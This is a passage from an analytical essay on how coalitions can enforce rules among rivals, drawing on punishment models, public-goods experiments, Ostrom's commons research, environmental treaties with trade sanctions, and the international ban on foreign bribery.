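A coalition below the critical share wastes its resources if it punishes. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model punishers who first check whether they have enough partners. People meet in groups of 18 that last for 25 periods on average. At the start, those willing to punish can signal it, which uses up enough resources that bluffing would leave them worse off. If enough others signal, they cooperate and together punish anyone who doesn't. If too few signal, they defect like everyone else.

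Punishers also lose less, both individually and in total, as more people join in. With $n$ punishers, each loses $k/n^2$ to punish one defector, where $k$ is what a lone punisher would lose. Four punishers therefore lose $k/16$ each and $k/4$ altogether. In the simple model above, by contrast, enforcers lose 2 for every 5 they inflict, however many take part.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set the cost of signaling, the loss to a punished defector and $k$ all at 1.5 times the cost of cooperating. They also assume that people who mean to cooperate fail to do so 10 percent of the time. If group members are unrelated, a population without punishers is stable, and punishers must be fairly common before they can spread, a threshold that resembles the critical share.

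The result changes if people are grouped with others of their own type slightly more often than by chance. The three researchers use a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Rare punishers can then spread if each act of cooperation brings the group four times what the cooperator gives up and each punisher needs no more than three partners. If the benefit is only twice what the cooperator gives up, they can't. When the rule requires at least four punishers among the 18 people, groups achieve about two thirds of the gains they could get with higher thresholds.

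In this model, the population settles into a mixture of punishers and second-order free riders, who obey but don't punish. In a group with more punishers than it needs, a punisher does better by shirking. But in a group with exactly as many as it needs, if one punisher stops, all punishment stops, and he loses the benefits of cooperation along with everyone else. A coalition might similarly discourage free riding with a pledge that takes effect only when a certain number of members have signed, if each member believes that his signature is needed.

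Agents with a side constraint can't copy the whole strategy, however. The model's punishers defect whenever they have too few partners, so waiting puts them at little disadvantage beyond that of signaling. An honest dealer can postpone a boycott until enough others have joined, but he can't lie in the meantime, so he is at a disadvantage the whole time, and the coalition may be shrinking while it waits.

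The model also assumes, optimistically, that violators who have been punished cooperate in later periods to avoid more punishment, so most of the punishing happens at the beginning. If a rival never gave in, the punishers would have to punish him in every period. Economies of scale would still help, but they would need enough money to outlast him.

### "Or anything else"

All these repairs make punishment more stable, but they don't make the rule more likely to be good. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that punishing both those who break a rule and those who fail to punish can stabilize any behavior, including behavior that is bad for everyone.

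Henrich and Boyd's model shows why. If mistakes are rare, a person gains roughly $Np\rho - C$ by obeying, where $p$ is the share of people who punish and $C$ is the cost of obeying. The group's benefit from obedience doesn't appear in this expression because he gets the same share of it whether he obeys or not, so it could be zero or negative without changing his choice.

Suppose a hundred dealers must all wear fur hats in August, and each dislikes wearing the hat as much as he would dislike a fine of 5. If a dealer takes his hat off, each of the other 99 fines him 1, for a total of 99, and anyone who doesn't collect the fine is fined too. So he wears the hat and fines anyone who doesn't. Even if every dealer wanted to abolish the rule, each would be worse off if he were the first to ignore it.

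Dealers who keep the sabbath could enforce a ban on sabbath trading in the same way as a ban on killing, though the case for banning trade is much weaker. Liars could also organize to boycott any dealer who warned farmers about lame horses. An honest coalition's advantage has to come from something other than joint punishment itself, such as greater wealth, better information, or other people's willingness to join.

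Groups with wasteful rules earn less, and Henrich and Boyd expect people to copy their more prosperous neighbors. Useful rules therefore have an advantage where people can compare groups and change their own practices. Sometimes people can also move between groups.

### Choosing to live with punishment

In an experiment published in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would move to a group with sanctions. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with the original software and instructions in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023). Twelve participants played 30 rounds. In each round, they chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

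Everyone then got another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, members could see what the others had contributed and spend tokens on rewarding or punishing them. Each token spent on rewarding a member gave that member one token, and each token spent on punishing a member took three away.

The original experiment had 84 participants in seven sets of twelve. In the first round, 37 percent chose the group with sanctions, and they earned about 39 tokens on average, compared with 44 in the other group. By the last round, 93 percent chose the group with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum of 52 each for a fully cooperative group without rewards or punishment. Members of the group without sanctions contributed an average of 3.2 tokens and earned 41.9.

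The original abstract, which Bownds (2006) quotes, calls the sanctioning institution the "undisputed winner" and says the other group was fully depopulated. This slightly overstates the result, since six people (7 percent of participants) still chose the group without sanctions in the last round.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich, the results met all the criteria they had set in advance. The group with sanctions was also ahead in Oxford and Warsaw, but its members' earnings in the last round were not significantly higher. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants chose that group in the last round. Unlike in the original experiment, most participants in every city already chose sanctions in the first round.

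A minority of punishers was enough. In the original experiment, about 22 percent of high contributors punished, and the share in the repeats ranged from 16 to 30 percent. This fits the mixture of punishers and compliers in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model. But earnings in the experiment did not determine who survived. A punisher who earned less than a complier in one round still started the next with the same 20 new tokens, so second-order free riders could not use earlier earnings to overtake punishers.

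The two groups also had separate pots. Someone in the group without sanctions couldn't take anything from contributors in the other group, so contributors escaped free riders by moving there. An honest dealer can't escape liars by moving across the road if they can still take his customers. The experiment gives good evidence that many people will come to prefer a group with enforcement once they see its results, but it doesn't test whether that group can control rivals who profit by staying outside.

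### When violators punish back

In these experiments, a free rider could also spend tokens to punish a generous member. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that this happened in all 16 cities studied, though far more in some than in others. The 1,120 participants were students, who played in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group gained from a contribution but the contributor lost by it.

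The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the latter, a member could pay one token to take three from another, up to ten payments per person. Herrmann and colleagues call punishment antisocial when its target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, and least common in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, varied widely across the cities.

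| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Melbourne's students contributed less than those in any other city when nobody could punish, so greater generosity alone can't explain their high contributions when punishment was possible. Across the 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

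Revenge probably explains part of this. Students who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but the most likely punishers were high contributors. Some may have disliked people who made them look bad, or wanted to finish ahead of everyone else. A few may have meant well and punished fellow contributors to make them give even more.

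In the simple model, retaliation raises the critical share from 43 percent to about 57 percent. Suppose violators strike back on the same terms, losing 2 percent for every 5 percent they inflict. Enforcers then grow at $g - 1 - 7(1-x)$ percent and violators at $g - 7x$ percent, so enforcers gain ground only if they hold more than 4/7 of the resources. When both sides can punish equally well, enforcers need half the resources to match their rivals and about 7 percentage points more to make up for their handicap. Lighter penalties might provoke less revenge, and villages and fisheries that police themselves often begin with small ones. But a penalty smaller than the handicap won't deter anyone.

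Herrmann and colleagues also found that antisocial punishment was harsher among students from countries where surveys showed more tolerance of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations among 16 groups of students, and the countries differ in many other ways. But they are evidence against the idea that private punishment can easily replace courts and police. Private punishment seems to work best among people who already trust public institutions to enforce rules fairly, and competitors with no common authority over them may have no such institutions.

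## What commons governance shows about enforcement without a ruler

Some villages have for centuries protected their pastures, forests, fishing grounds and irrigation canals by punishing rule-breakers, with little help from police or courts. These are commons, shared resources where each person's use leaves less for the others. A villager who limits his use to preserve the resource is in the same position as the honest dealer. As Dietz and Ostrom (2002) point out in *The Drama of the Commons*, if his neighbors don't limit theirs too, the resource still collapses, and he has also given up what he could have taken.

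### A meadow with two herders

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He argued that people behave responsibly when social arrangements coerce them, and he called for "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". On the usual reading, he left only two remedies. The state could manage the resource itself, or divide it among private owners and enforce their property rights.

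The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought that both remedies could fail and that neither was the only option. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she imagines two herders who share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns 0. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both overgraze.

Suppose the government now fines overgrazers 2. If its inspector never makes a mistake, the fine works, because a herder with a restrained neighbor earns 9 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back. But if the inspector is right only 70 percent of the time, he fines 70 percent of overgrazers and 30 percent of innocent herders. With a restrained neighbor, overgrazing then earns 9.6 on average and restraint earns 9.4. Both herders overgraze again, and each ends up with −1.4 on average, which is worse than having no inspector.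 With these numbers, the fine works only if the inspector is right more than 75 percent of the time, and a distant official may know too little about the meadow to be that accurate.

State control can also destroy restraint that already exists. When Nepal nationalized its forests, villagers who had looked after them for generations thought the forests were no longer theirs and began taking whatever they could. The government started handing forests back in 1978. Private ownership has different problems. If rain falls on a different part of a meadow each year, dividing the meadow between two herders leaves one with spare grass and the other with hungry animals. Private ownership is also impractical for a shoal of fish, which nobody can fence in.

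In Ostrom's alternative, the herders write their own contract and hire someone to enforce it. The contract takes effect only if both agree, and they split the enforcer's fee. If the fee is 4, each herder earns 8 instead of 0. Because the herders know the meadow and see each other's animals every day, the enforcer may not need inspectors. Ostrom didn't think this would always work, since herders can misjudge how much grass there is and an enforcer can break his promise to act.

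### Fishing by lot in Alanya

Her best-known example is Alanya, a town on Turkey's Mediterranean coast where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative began trying out ways to share the spots, and after more than a decade they had a system that worked.

Each September, the fishers list everyone who may take part. Anyone with a fishing license qualifies, including the half of the fishers who don't belong to the cooperative. They also list the fishing sites by name, spaced so that a net at one site doesn't block the fish from reaching the next. Then they draw lots for their starting sites. Every day, each fisher moves one site east from September to January, and one site west from January to May, when the fish migrate the other way. Everyone therefore has the same chance at the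 best sites.

When boats outnumber sites, some fishers draw blanks and wait to be rotated in, according to *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file in the SES Library, an online archive at Arizona State University. In 1983, 37 boats shared 34 sites, so a boat would have sat out about one day in twelve. Its crew could spend the day mending nets or fishing with lines.

The system doesn't need guards, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early in the morning and will meet anyone who tries to take it. He will defend it, by force if necessary, and the others will back him because their own turns depend on the same rule. Second-order free riding is hardly a problem, since the person who would lose from the cheating is already there to stop it. Ostrom writes that the fishers easily settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse, though SES Library also mentions threats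 of violence.

It also helps that people gain little by cheating. Kaivanto (2018) shows with game theory that lotteries for fishing sites can be fair and also raise the total expected value of a fishery. Suppose a good site is worth 10 a day and a poor one 4, but two boats at the same site would interfere with each other and earn 2 each. Without a rule, two fishers may fight over the good site. Once they have drawn lots, the loser earns 4 at the poor site and would earn only 2 by following the winner, so he has no reason to cheat. Their problem is more like agreeing which side of the road to drive on than like a prisoner's dilemma.

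Limiting the number of fishers is harder, because a newcomer can gain even if his arrival makes the group poorer. Alanya's rules don't set a limit, and Turkish law required fishers to have licenses but didn't limit the number of licenses. Ostrom called Alanya's system fragile because taking turns wouldn't protect anyone's income if many more people wanted to fish. That hadn't happened by 1985. SES Library lists 40 small boats for that year, down from 45 in the late 1970s.

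### The village that couldn't keep newcomers out

In Mawelle, a fishing village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka, crews fished with nets half a mile long, which they hauled in from the beach. There was room for only two nets at a time, so the owners launched them in a fixed order. Paul Alexander, who studied the village for two years, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was. During his stay there were three murders and seventeen other assaults that caused serious injuries, so the lack of disputes was not because the villagers were peaceful.

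The village could make good use of only 20 to 30 nets. A 1933 law capped the number at the 32 already in use, but officials didn't enforce it. Fish prices quadrupled between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets. In 1964 David Mahattea, an entrepreneur who wanted to add more, asked his member of parliament for help. Four of his supporters came to the annual registration with nets borrowed from another village, and an official eventually registered the nets. The leader of another faction then got the same favor from an opposition politician. Together, the two men added 24 nets to the existing 84.

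The other fishers found a way to keep the new nets from getting a turn. One family owned shares in both net 1 and net 84. After net 83 had its turn, the family held back net 84 and launched net 1, which restarted the cycle before the new nets were reached. This worked until 1966, when crews launched net 1 and net 85 at the same time and fought at sea. Mahattea had warned the police in advance. Three jeeps full of armed officers arrived to prevent a riot, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. The villagers could enforce rules against each other but not against Mahattea, because he could call in the police. In 1971, the average net went into the water only seven times.

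### Eight design principles

Ostrom compared such cases with commons that had lasted for generations, including Swiss mountain pastures, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation systems. She identified eight "design principles" that the lasting ones shared, though she called the list speculative. Each makes enforcement easier.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise outsiders take what the members save, and nobody knows whom to stop.
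2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who get more contribute more. In the Spanish systems, farmers who receive the most water pay the largest share of the fees. People have less reason to evade a rule that they think is fair.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them, so they can replace a rule that turns out to be unenforceable.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Spanish water guards keep part of the fines they impose, and users can easily fire a lazy guard.
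5. Penalties start small and rise with serious or repeated offenses, up to banishment. A small fine reminds an occasional offender that other cheats get caught too, while a large one might turn him against the whole system.
6. There is a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. If every household must send one person to clean the canals, somebody has to decide whether a child of nine counts. If he does, other households will soon send children too.
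7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. If it doesn't, an offender can go over his neighbors' heads, as Mahattea did.
8. Large systems have several layers. Farmers who share a small canal deal with its problems themselves, and a larger organization looks after the main canal.

Together, these features let people make a conditional promise to follow the rules as long as most others do. Monitoring shows them that the others are keeping the promise, and punishment deals with the few who aren't. Ostrom found that cooperation in real commons could continue despite violations, although some theories assume that a single one will make everyone give up. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone stole wood from the common forest at night. Inspectors who saw it kept quiet, because they felt sorry for the thieves and expected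 the hardship to pass. The thieves tried to take no more than they desperately needed, and the forest survived.

### Testing the principles on other commons

Ostrom drew her principles from commons she already knew had lasted, so other researchers needed to test them on different cases. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies and coded 77 separate cases from them. They recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which of Ostrom's principles it met. They also split three of the principles in two.

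| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Contributions match benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
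| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties start small and rise | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap way to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government accepts users' right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The totals vary because many studies didn't mention every feature. All of the features were more common among the successes, but some made much more difference than others. Having monitors was fairly common among the failures too, but monitors who were users or answered to the users were present in almost all the successes and in only one of the nine failures.

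These counts don't prove that the features cause success. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 village-managed forests in India which found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers attributed this to villagers hiring guards when a forest is already in trouble. The coding also followed each study's judgment about what had worked, so any bias in those studies carried over into the table.

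Some scholars think the principles are too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping territories and negotiate access as they go. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend time reaching consensus about water rather than impose penalties. Cox and colleagues found that such criticism came mostly from theoretical work, while field studies generally supported the principles.

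### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

Lasting commons usually have both agreements and penalties, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested them separately and together in experiments on shared resources. In some experiments, participants could talk, either once or repeatedly, but couldn't punish each other. In others, they could punish each other repeatedly but couldn't talk. In a third set, they talked once and could then punish each other repeatedly. Ostrom and her colleagues concluded that self-governance is possible.

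In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Ostrom reports that participants in the three researchers' experiments took too much when they chose anonymously and in silence, as the standard theory predicts, but that the prediction failed when they could talk face to face.

Punishment can use up the gains it protects. If a group's catch rises by 10 but its members spend 4 on punishing and lose 8 in penalties, they are worse off than before. Talking uses up much less of the gains. But the people in these experiments all drew on the same resource, so they all had something to gain from an agreement. Talking may not change the behavior of a rival who is already winning.

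### Who the rule protects

Fishers who limit their catch protect their own future income, whereas the honest dealers' rule mainly protects farmers, who aren't dealers and don't attend the dealers' meetings. Ostrom deliberately left cases of harm to outsiders out of her study. She chose situations in which users could seriously harm one another but not outsiders, which excluded most pollution, and she also excluded groups that could control enough of a market to affect prices. We can therefore learn little from her evidence about whether a group will enforce a rule for somebody else's benefit.

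Applying her principles to such a rule could even make things worse. Monitors who answer to the users work well when the users are also the victims. But an inspector who answers to horse dealers might keep his job by overlooking lies that make all of them richer. To protect the farmers, he would have to answer to them as well.

A moral constraint may also leave less room for violations than a rule for managing a commons. Yamanaka's forest could recover from a few hard winters of theft, but a killing cannot be undone. Overlooking small offenses to keep members loyal may be a sensible way to manage a forest, but a community that overlooks killings for the same reason has failed the people it was supposed to protect.

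Getting everyone to agree is also harder with moral constraints. Ostrom's two herders both sign an agreement because both would otherwise overgraze and earn nothing. If one refuses on principle to overgraze, the other has no reason to sign, just as a liar gains nothing from a rule against lying that his honest rival already follows.

Another problem is that expelling a competitor may not stop him from competing. Ostrom's villages mostly needed only to keep outsiders away from a shared resource, such as fishing waters, and banishment is a terrible punishment for someone who has no other way to make a living. Honest dealers can throw a liar out of their fair, but he may still take their customers from outside it, so they need to change what outsiders do.

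Some moral rules resemble a commons more closely. Suppose the dealers agree not to poison each other's horses. Ostrom's principles might work well here because every dealer has horses to lose, everyone would notice a dead one, and the dealers meet at the same fair each year. The principles are likely to help most when a constraint protects the competitors themselves and least when it protects people who have no say in the rules.

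### With no government above them

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses Ostrom's work to argue that competition could be kept in check without a world government. He worries that competition may push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent this by banning practices that give an advantage but do long-term harm. He also considers strong cooperation among many independent parties as a safeguard, and his main example is the Alanya fishery.

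He describes Alanya as more self-sufficient than it was. He writes that the fishers needed no outside power and agreed to limit the number of licenses, but in Ostrom's account they had no such limit. The fishers did the daily monitoring and enforcement themselves, but national legislation gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and each year the fishers deposited their signed list with the mayor and the local police. Ostrom thought this made the system more legitimate, though according to SES Library the agreement wasn't legally binding.

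Other Turkish fisheries show how much the state can matter. According to SES Library, the law gave a fishing cooperative exclusive rights in the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, and its members patrolled the boundaries successfully. At Bodrum, the government encouraged some fishers to build larger trawlers and rarely enforced the rule requiring trawlers to stay three miles from the shore. Catches per boat fell sharply, and by 1983 the local cooperative had disappeared.

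In the cases that Cox and colleagues collected, the state's approval looks helpful but not decisive. Three of the 31 successful communities managed without official acceptance of their right to organize, and 13 of the 20 that failed had it. But even a community without official approval is in a country with courts and police. Each of Ostrom's cases was within a single country, and none involved more than about 15,000 users. A fisher who shot another over a good site could expect the government to come after him, but a government that attacks its neighbor has no such authority above it.

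A weaker form of Assadi's argument still holds. He needs only to show that cooperation without a world government is possible, and Ostrom refuted the general claim that people can't restrain themselves unless a ruler makes and enforces the rules. But we can't infer from the villages she studied how likely such cooperation is among rivals who have no government above them, may not depend on the same resource, and may each be strong enough to survive being shut out. Assadi's other main example, the international campaign to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is better evidence on this point because the parties were states.

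## Getting rivals to join: treaties backed by exclusion from trade

A country can't shut another out of the atmosphere or the world market the way a village can ban a cheat from its fishing grounds, but it can propose a treaty. Because no higher authority can enforce a treaty between states, it lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modeled such agreements both as a single bargain and as a relationship that continues indefinitely. In both models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

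### Why voluntary treaties stay small

In a simple model, $N$ countries pollute the same sea. A country that cuts its pollution by $q$ pays $\frac{a}{2}q^2$, so each further unit costs more to cut than the last. Each unit cut by any country gives every country a benefit of $b$.

A country acting alone keeps cutting until the next unit would cost it more than $b$, which happens at $q = b/a$. If $k$ countries form a coalition and count the benefit to every member, each of them cuts $kb/a$. A coalition of ten therefore asks each member to cut ten times as much as it would alone.

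Now suppose that one member leaves, and measure everything in units of $b^2/a$. Its own cuts fall from $k$ to 1, which costs it $k-1$ in cleaner water. The other $k-1$ members have one country fewer to care about, so each of them cuts one unit less, and the leaver loses another $k-1$. But it also saves $(k^2-1)/2$ by cutting less. Staying pays only if

$$2(k-1) \ge \frac{k^2-1}{2},$$

which simplifies to $k \le 3$. The number of countries around the sea, $N$, has dropped out. Whether there are five or two hundred, no more than three will stay in a coalition.

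With a hundred countries and $a = b = 1$, countries acting alone cut 100 units in total, and each gets a net benefit of 99.5. A coalition of three raises the total to 106. If all hundred cooperated, they would cut 10,000 units and each would get a net benefit of 5,000, but a country that left would get about 9,800 because it would still benefit from the others' cuts.

Other cost and benefit curves change the ceiling slightly, and some allow large coalitions. But real treaties are clearly bigger than three countries. According to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries, and more than three quarters have more than five. One explanation is that many of them require little. In the first stage of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels.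 Leaving can also be easy. The United States faced no penalty when it gave notice in 2019 that it would quit the Paris climate agreement, as Pomerleau (2020) notes in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*.

Agents with a side constraint do worse in this model than ordinary countries. Half of an ordinary member's reason to stay is that the others would relax their efforts if it left. Agents who restrain themselves on principle would not relax, which keeps their coalition from shrinking but also removes that inducement to join. A newcomer would gain only $k-1$ by joining and lose $(k^2-1)/2$, which is always more, so no country joins them, not even a second or third.

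### What losing trade changes

Members can give outsiders a new reason to join by refusing to trade with them. Suppose the treaty now requires a fixed cut of 10 units from each of the hundred countries. Joining raises a country's costs by 49.5 and its benefits from its own cuts by 9, so it loses 40.5. But if trade with each member is worth 1 to an outsider, staying out loses it 41 once the treaty has 41 members, and from then on every outsider does better by joining. Once all hundred have joined, each ends up with 950 instead of 99.5, and no country has to boycott another.

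A boycott with fewer than 41 members fails, and it also hurts its members. If 20 of 100 countries refuse to trade with the other 80, each outsider loses 20 trading partners and each member loses 80. A few honest dealers had the same problem when they boycotted a fair full of liars. Countries can avoid this problem by signing a treaty that takes effect only when enough of them have ratified it.

The threat can also enforce only limited cuts. If the required cut were 20 units instead of 10, a country that joined would lose 180.5, while one that stayed out would lose at most 99 trading partners. Countries would then leave even a treaty that all of them had joined.

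### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty with such a threat. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but decided that customs officers couldn't identify those goods.

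By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, though trade measures were probably not the only reason. From 1990 rich members also agreed to pay poorer ones for the cost of switching away from CFCs, and China and India joined after that. Chemical companies had found substitutes. The United States expected cutting CFCs to prevent so many skin cancers that it would have been worthwhile even if few other countries had followed. Complying was therefore only a small handicap for the countries that mattered most. Because almost every country joined, there was also little chance to see how outsiders would have coped with a long exclusion from trade.

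### Tariffs for a climate club

Fossil fuels are harder to give up than CFCs. *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020) argues that the Kyoto and Paris agreements relied on voluntary participation, which invites free riding. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" instead. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution was caused by making them.

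In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested this in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5 percent to bring in most of them, and at $100, even a 10 percent tariff left many outside. As in the example of the hundred countries, a rule that costs its followers more needs a larger penalty.

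Unlike a boycott, a small tariff can benefit a large importer that imposes it, partly because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. This gives members their own reason to impose the penalty, so they are much less tempted to leave punishment to others. But if outsiders retaliate with tariffs of their own, imposing the penalty again harms members.

The closest policy to a climate club now in force is the European Union's carbon border charge. *What Is a Climate Club?* distinguishes the two: a club uses trade penalties to enforce participation, while a border charge only taxes the carbon in imported goods. The European charge covers cement, iron and steel, aluminum, fertilizer, electricity and hydrogen. For more than two years importers only had to report emissions, but they have owed the charge on imports since 1 January 2026. Under rules the EU adopted in 2025, they start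 buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. The charge begins at a small fraction of its eventual level and rises until 2034, while European factories gradually lose the free emission permits that now shield them.

If a foreign government already charges for carbon, importers can deduct what the producer paid from Europe's border charge, so the government has some reason to collect the money itself instead of leaving it to Europe. But a country that sells little steel or cement to Europe loses almost nothing by staying out, whereas a club's tariff would fall on all its exports to members.

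The charge protects an honest competitor only in its home market. A European steelmaker that pays for its carbon no longer loses customers in Europe to a rival that doesn't. But when the two compete for a contract in Brazil, only the European firm pays for its carbon. Countries can't rely on a border charge at all to enforce a constraint on how firms behave outside their home countries.

### One country bans foreign bribes

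Bribery is a case of this kind. It is closer to the honest dealers' constraint than pollution is, because many people would refuse to pay a bribe even if their refusal didn't change how many others paid.

In 1977 the United States became the first country to ban its companies from bribing foreign officials. Senator William Proxmire introduced the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act after a series of scandals, and it passed easily with support from both parties. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), even the chairman of Gulf Oil, a company involved in the scandals, endorsed it. The Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it as unnecessary and unenforceable.

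American firms were soon complaining that they lost contracts to rivals who still paid bribes. Some governments, including West Germany's, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. The disadvantage was plausible, though the firms also had an obvious interest in blaming bribery rather than admitting that a rival was better. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, write that the complaints played a critical role in American efforts to bind other countries too.

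In 1988 Congress told the president to negotiate with the other members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Negotiators finished the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and it took effect in 1999. The 29 OECD members and five other countries signed it, and it now has 46 parties. Jensen and Malesky (2017) report in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* that the original signatories produced 64 percent of the world's exports and 85 percent of its overseas direct investment.

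Like the honest dealer, but on a world scale, American diplomats argued for the convention mainly as a matter of fairness between competitors. "It was all about commerce in the beginning," one participant recalls in the International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*.

### Signing without enforcing

Each signatory promised to make foreign bribery a crime at home. But a government that prosecutes its own exporters helps foreign competitors win contracts, so every government would like the others to enforce the ban without enforcing it itself. The convention has no trade penalty for this. It relies on other members to visit each country and publish a report that the country can't block. One report criticized Australia because only one of the 28 foreign bribery referrals its police had received had led to prosecutions. The head of the OECD's bribery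 group, Drago Kos, admitted that the procedure depends on countries caring about their image.

Many signatories cared little about enforcement. Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, found that only 10 of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed any cases by 2009. Eight still had completed none more than twenty years after the convention took effect. The United States completed dozens in some years.

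The United States also prosecuted foreign companies. Its law covers any company with shares listed on an American exchange, as well as anyone who acts to further a bribe while in American territory. A German manufacturer could avoid part of the law's reach by staying off the New York Stock Exchange, but it would lose access to many investors. This works much like exclusion from trade, because outsiders can enter a large market only if they follow its rule everywhere.

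The law firm Arnold & Porter (2012) reported that nine of the ten companies that had paid the largest penalties under the American law were foreign. In 2011, foreign companies made up 41 percent of the companies under investigation and paid 72 percent of the penalties.

In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) argued that these prosecutions persuaded other governments to enforce the ban themselves. They found that, from 1998 to 2008, a country was twenty times more likely to enforce its own law after the United States had prosecuted one of its companies. Germany and Britain, for instance, began to enforce theirs only after American authorities had opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace. In their view, a government can comfortably ignore bribery until a foreign prosecutor embarrasses it and frightens its firms.

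Acorn and Allen repeated the analysis with official data up to 2018. The effect of American prosecutions on a country's first case remained, but it was 80 to 85 percent smaller. They then counted later cases as well, since a government that has changed its habits should go on prosecuting. On that measure, they couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. A better predictor was how much a country exported to places with a lot of corruption. Germany and Britain do a lot of business in such places, so prosecutors on both sides of the Atlantic were likely to pursue their firms.

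The later analysis is more convincing because it has ten more years of data and a fairer test of lasting change. American prosecutors could punish foreign violators, which directly reduced the disadvantage of honest firms competing with them. But there is little evidence that these prosecutors led other governments to enforce the rules too.

### Did firms stop bribing?

A law may change what firms admit without changing what they do. Jensen and Malesky found a way around this problem in Vietnam, where firms from many countries compete under the same local officials. They asked managers how many items on a list they had used to speed up their business registration, but not which ones. Half of the managers saw three harmless items, such as following the procedures on a website. The other half saw the same list plus "paid informal charge to expedite procedures". No manager had to admit to paying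 a bribe, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of firms that paid. The averages were 1.63 items for the first group and 1.88 for the second, so about 25 percent of firms had paid.

The OECD's inspections became much tougher in 2010, when reviewers began to look at how governments dealt with particular companies. Jensen and Malesky compared firms that registered before this change with firms that registered after it.

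| Firms' home country | Paid a bribe, before 2010 | Paid a bribe, from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| In the convention | 30% | 22% |
| Outside it | 21% | 27% |

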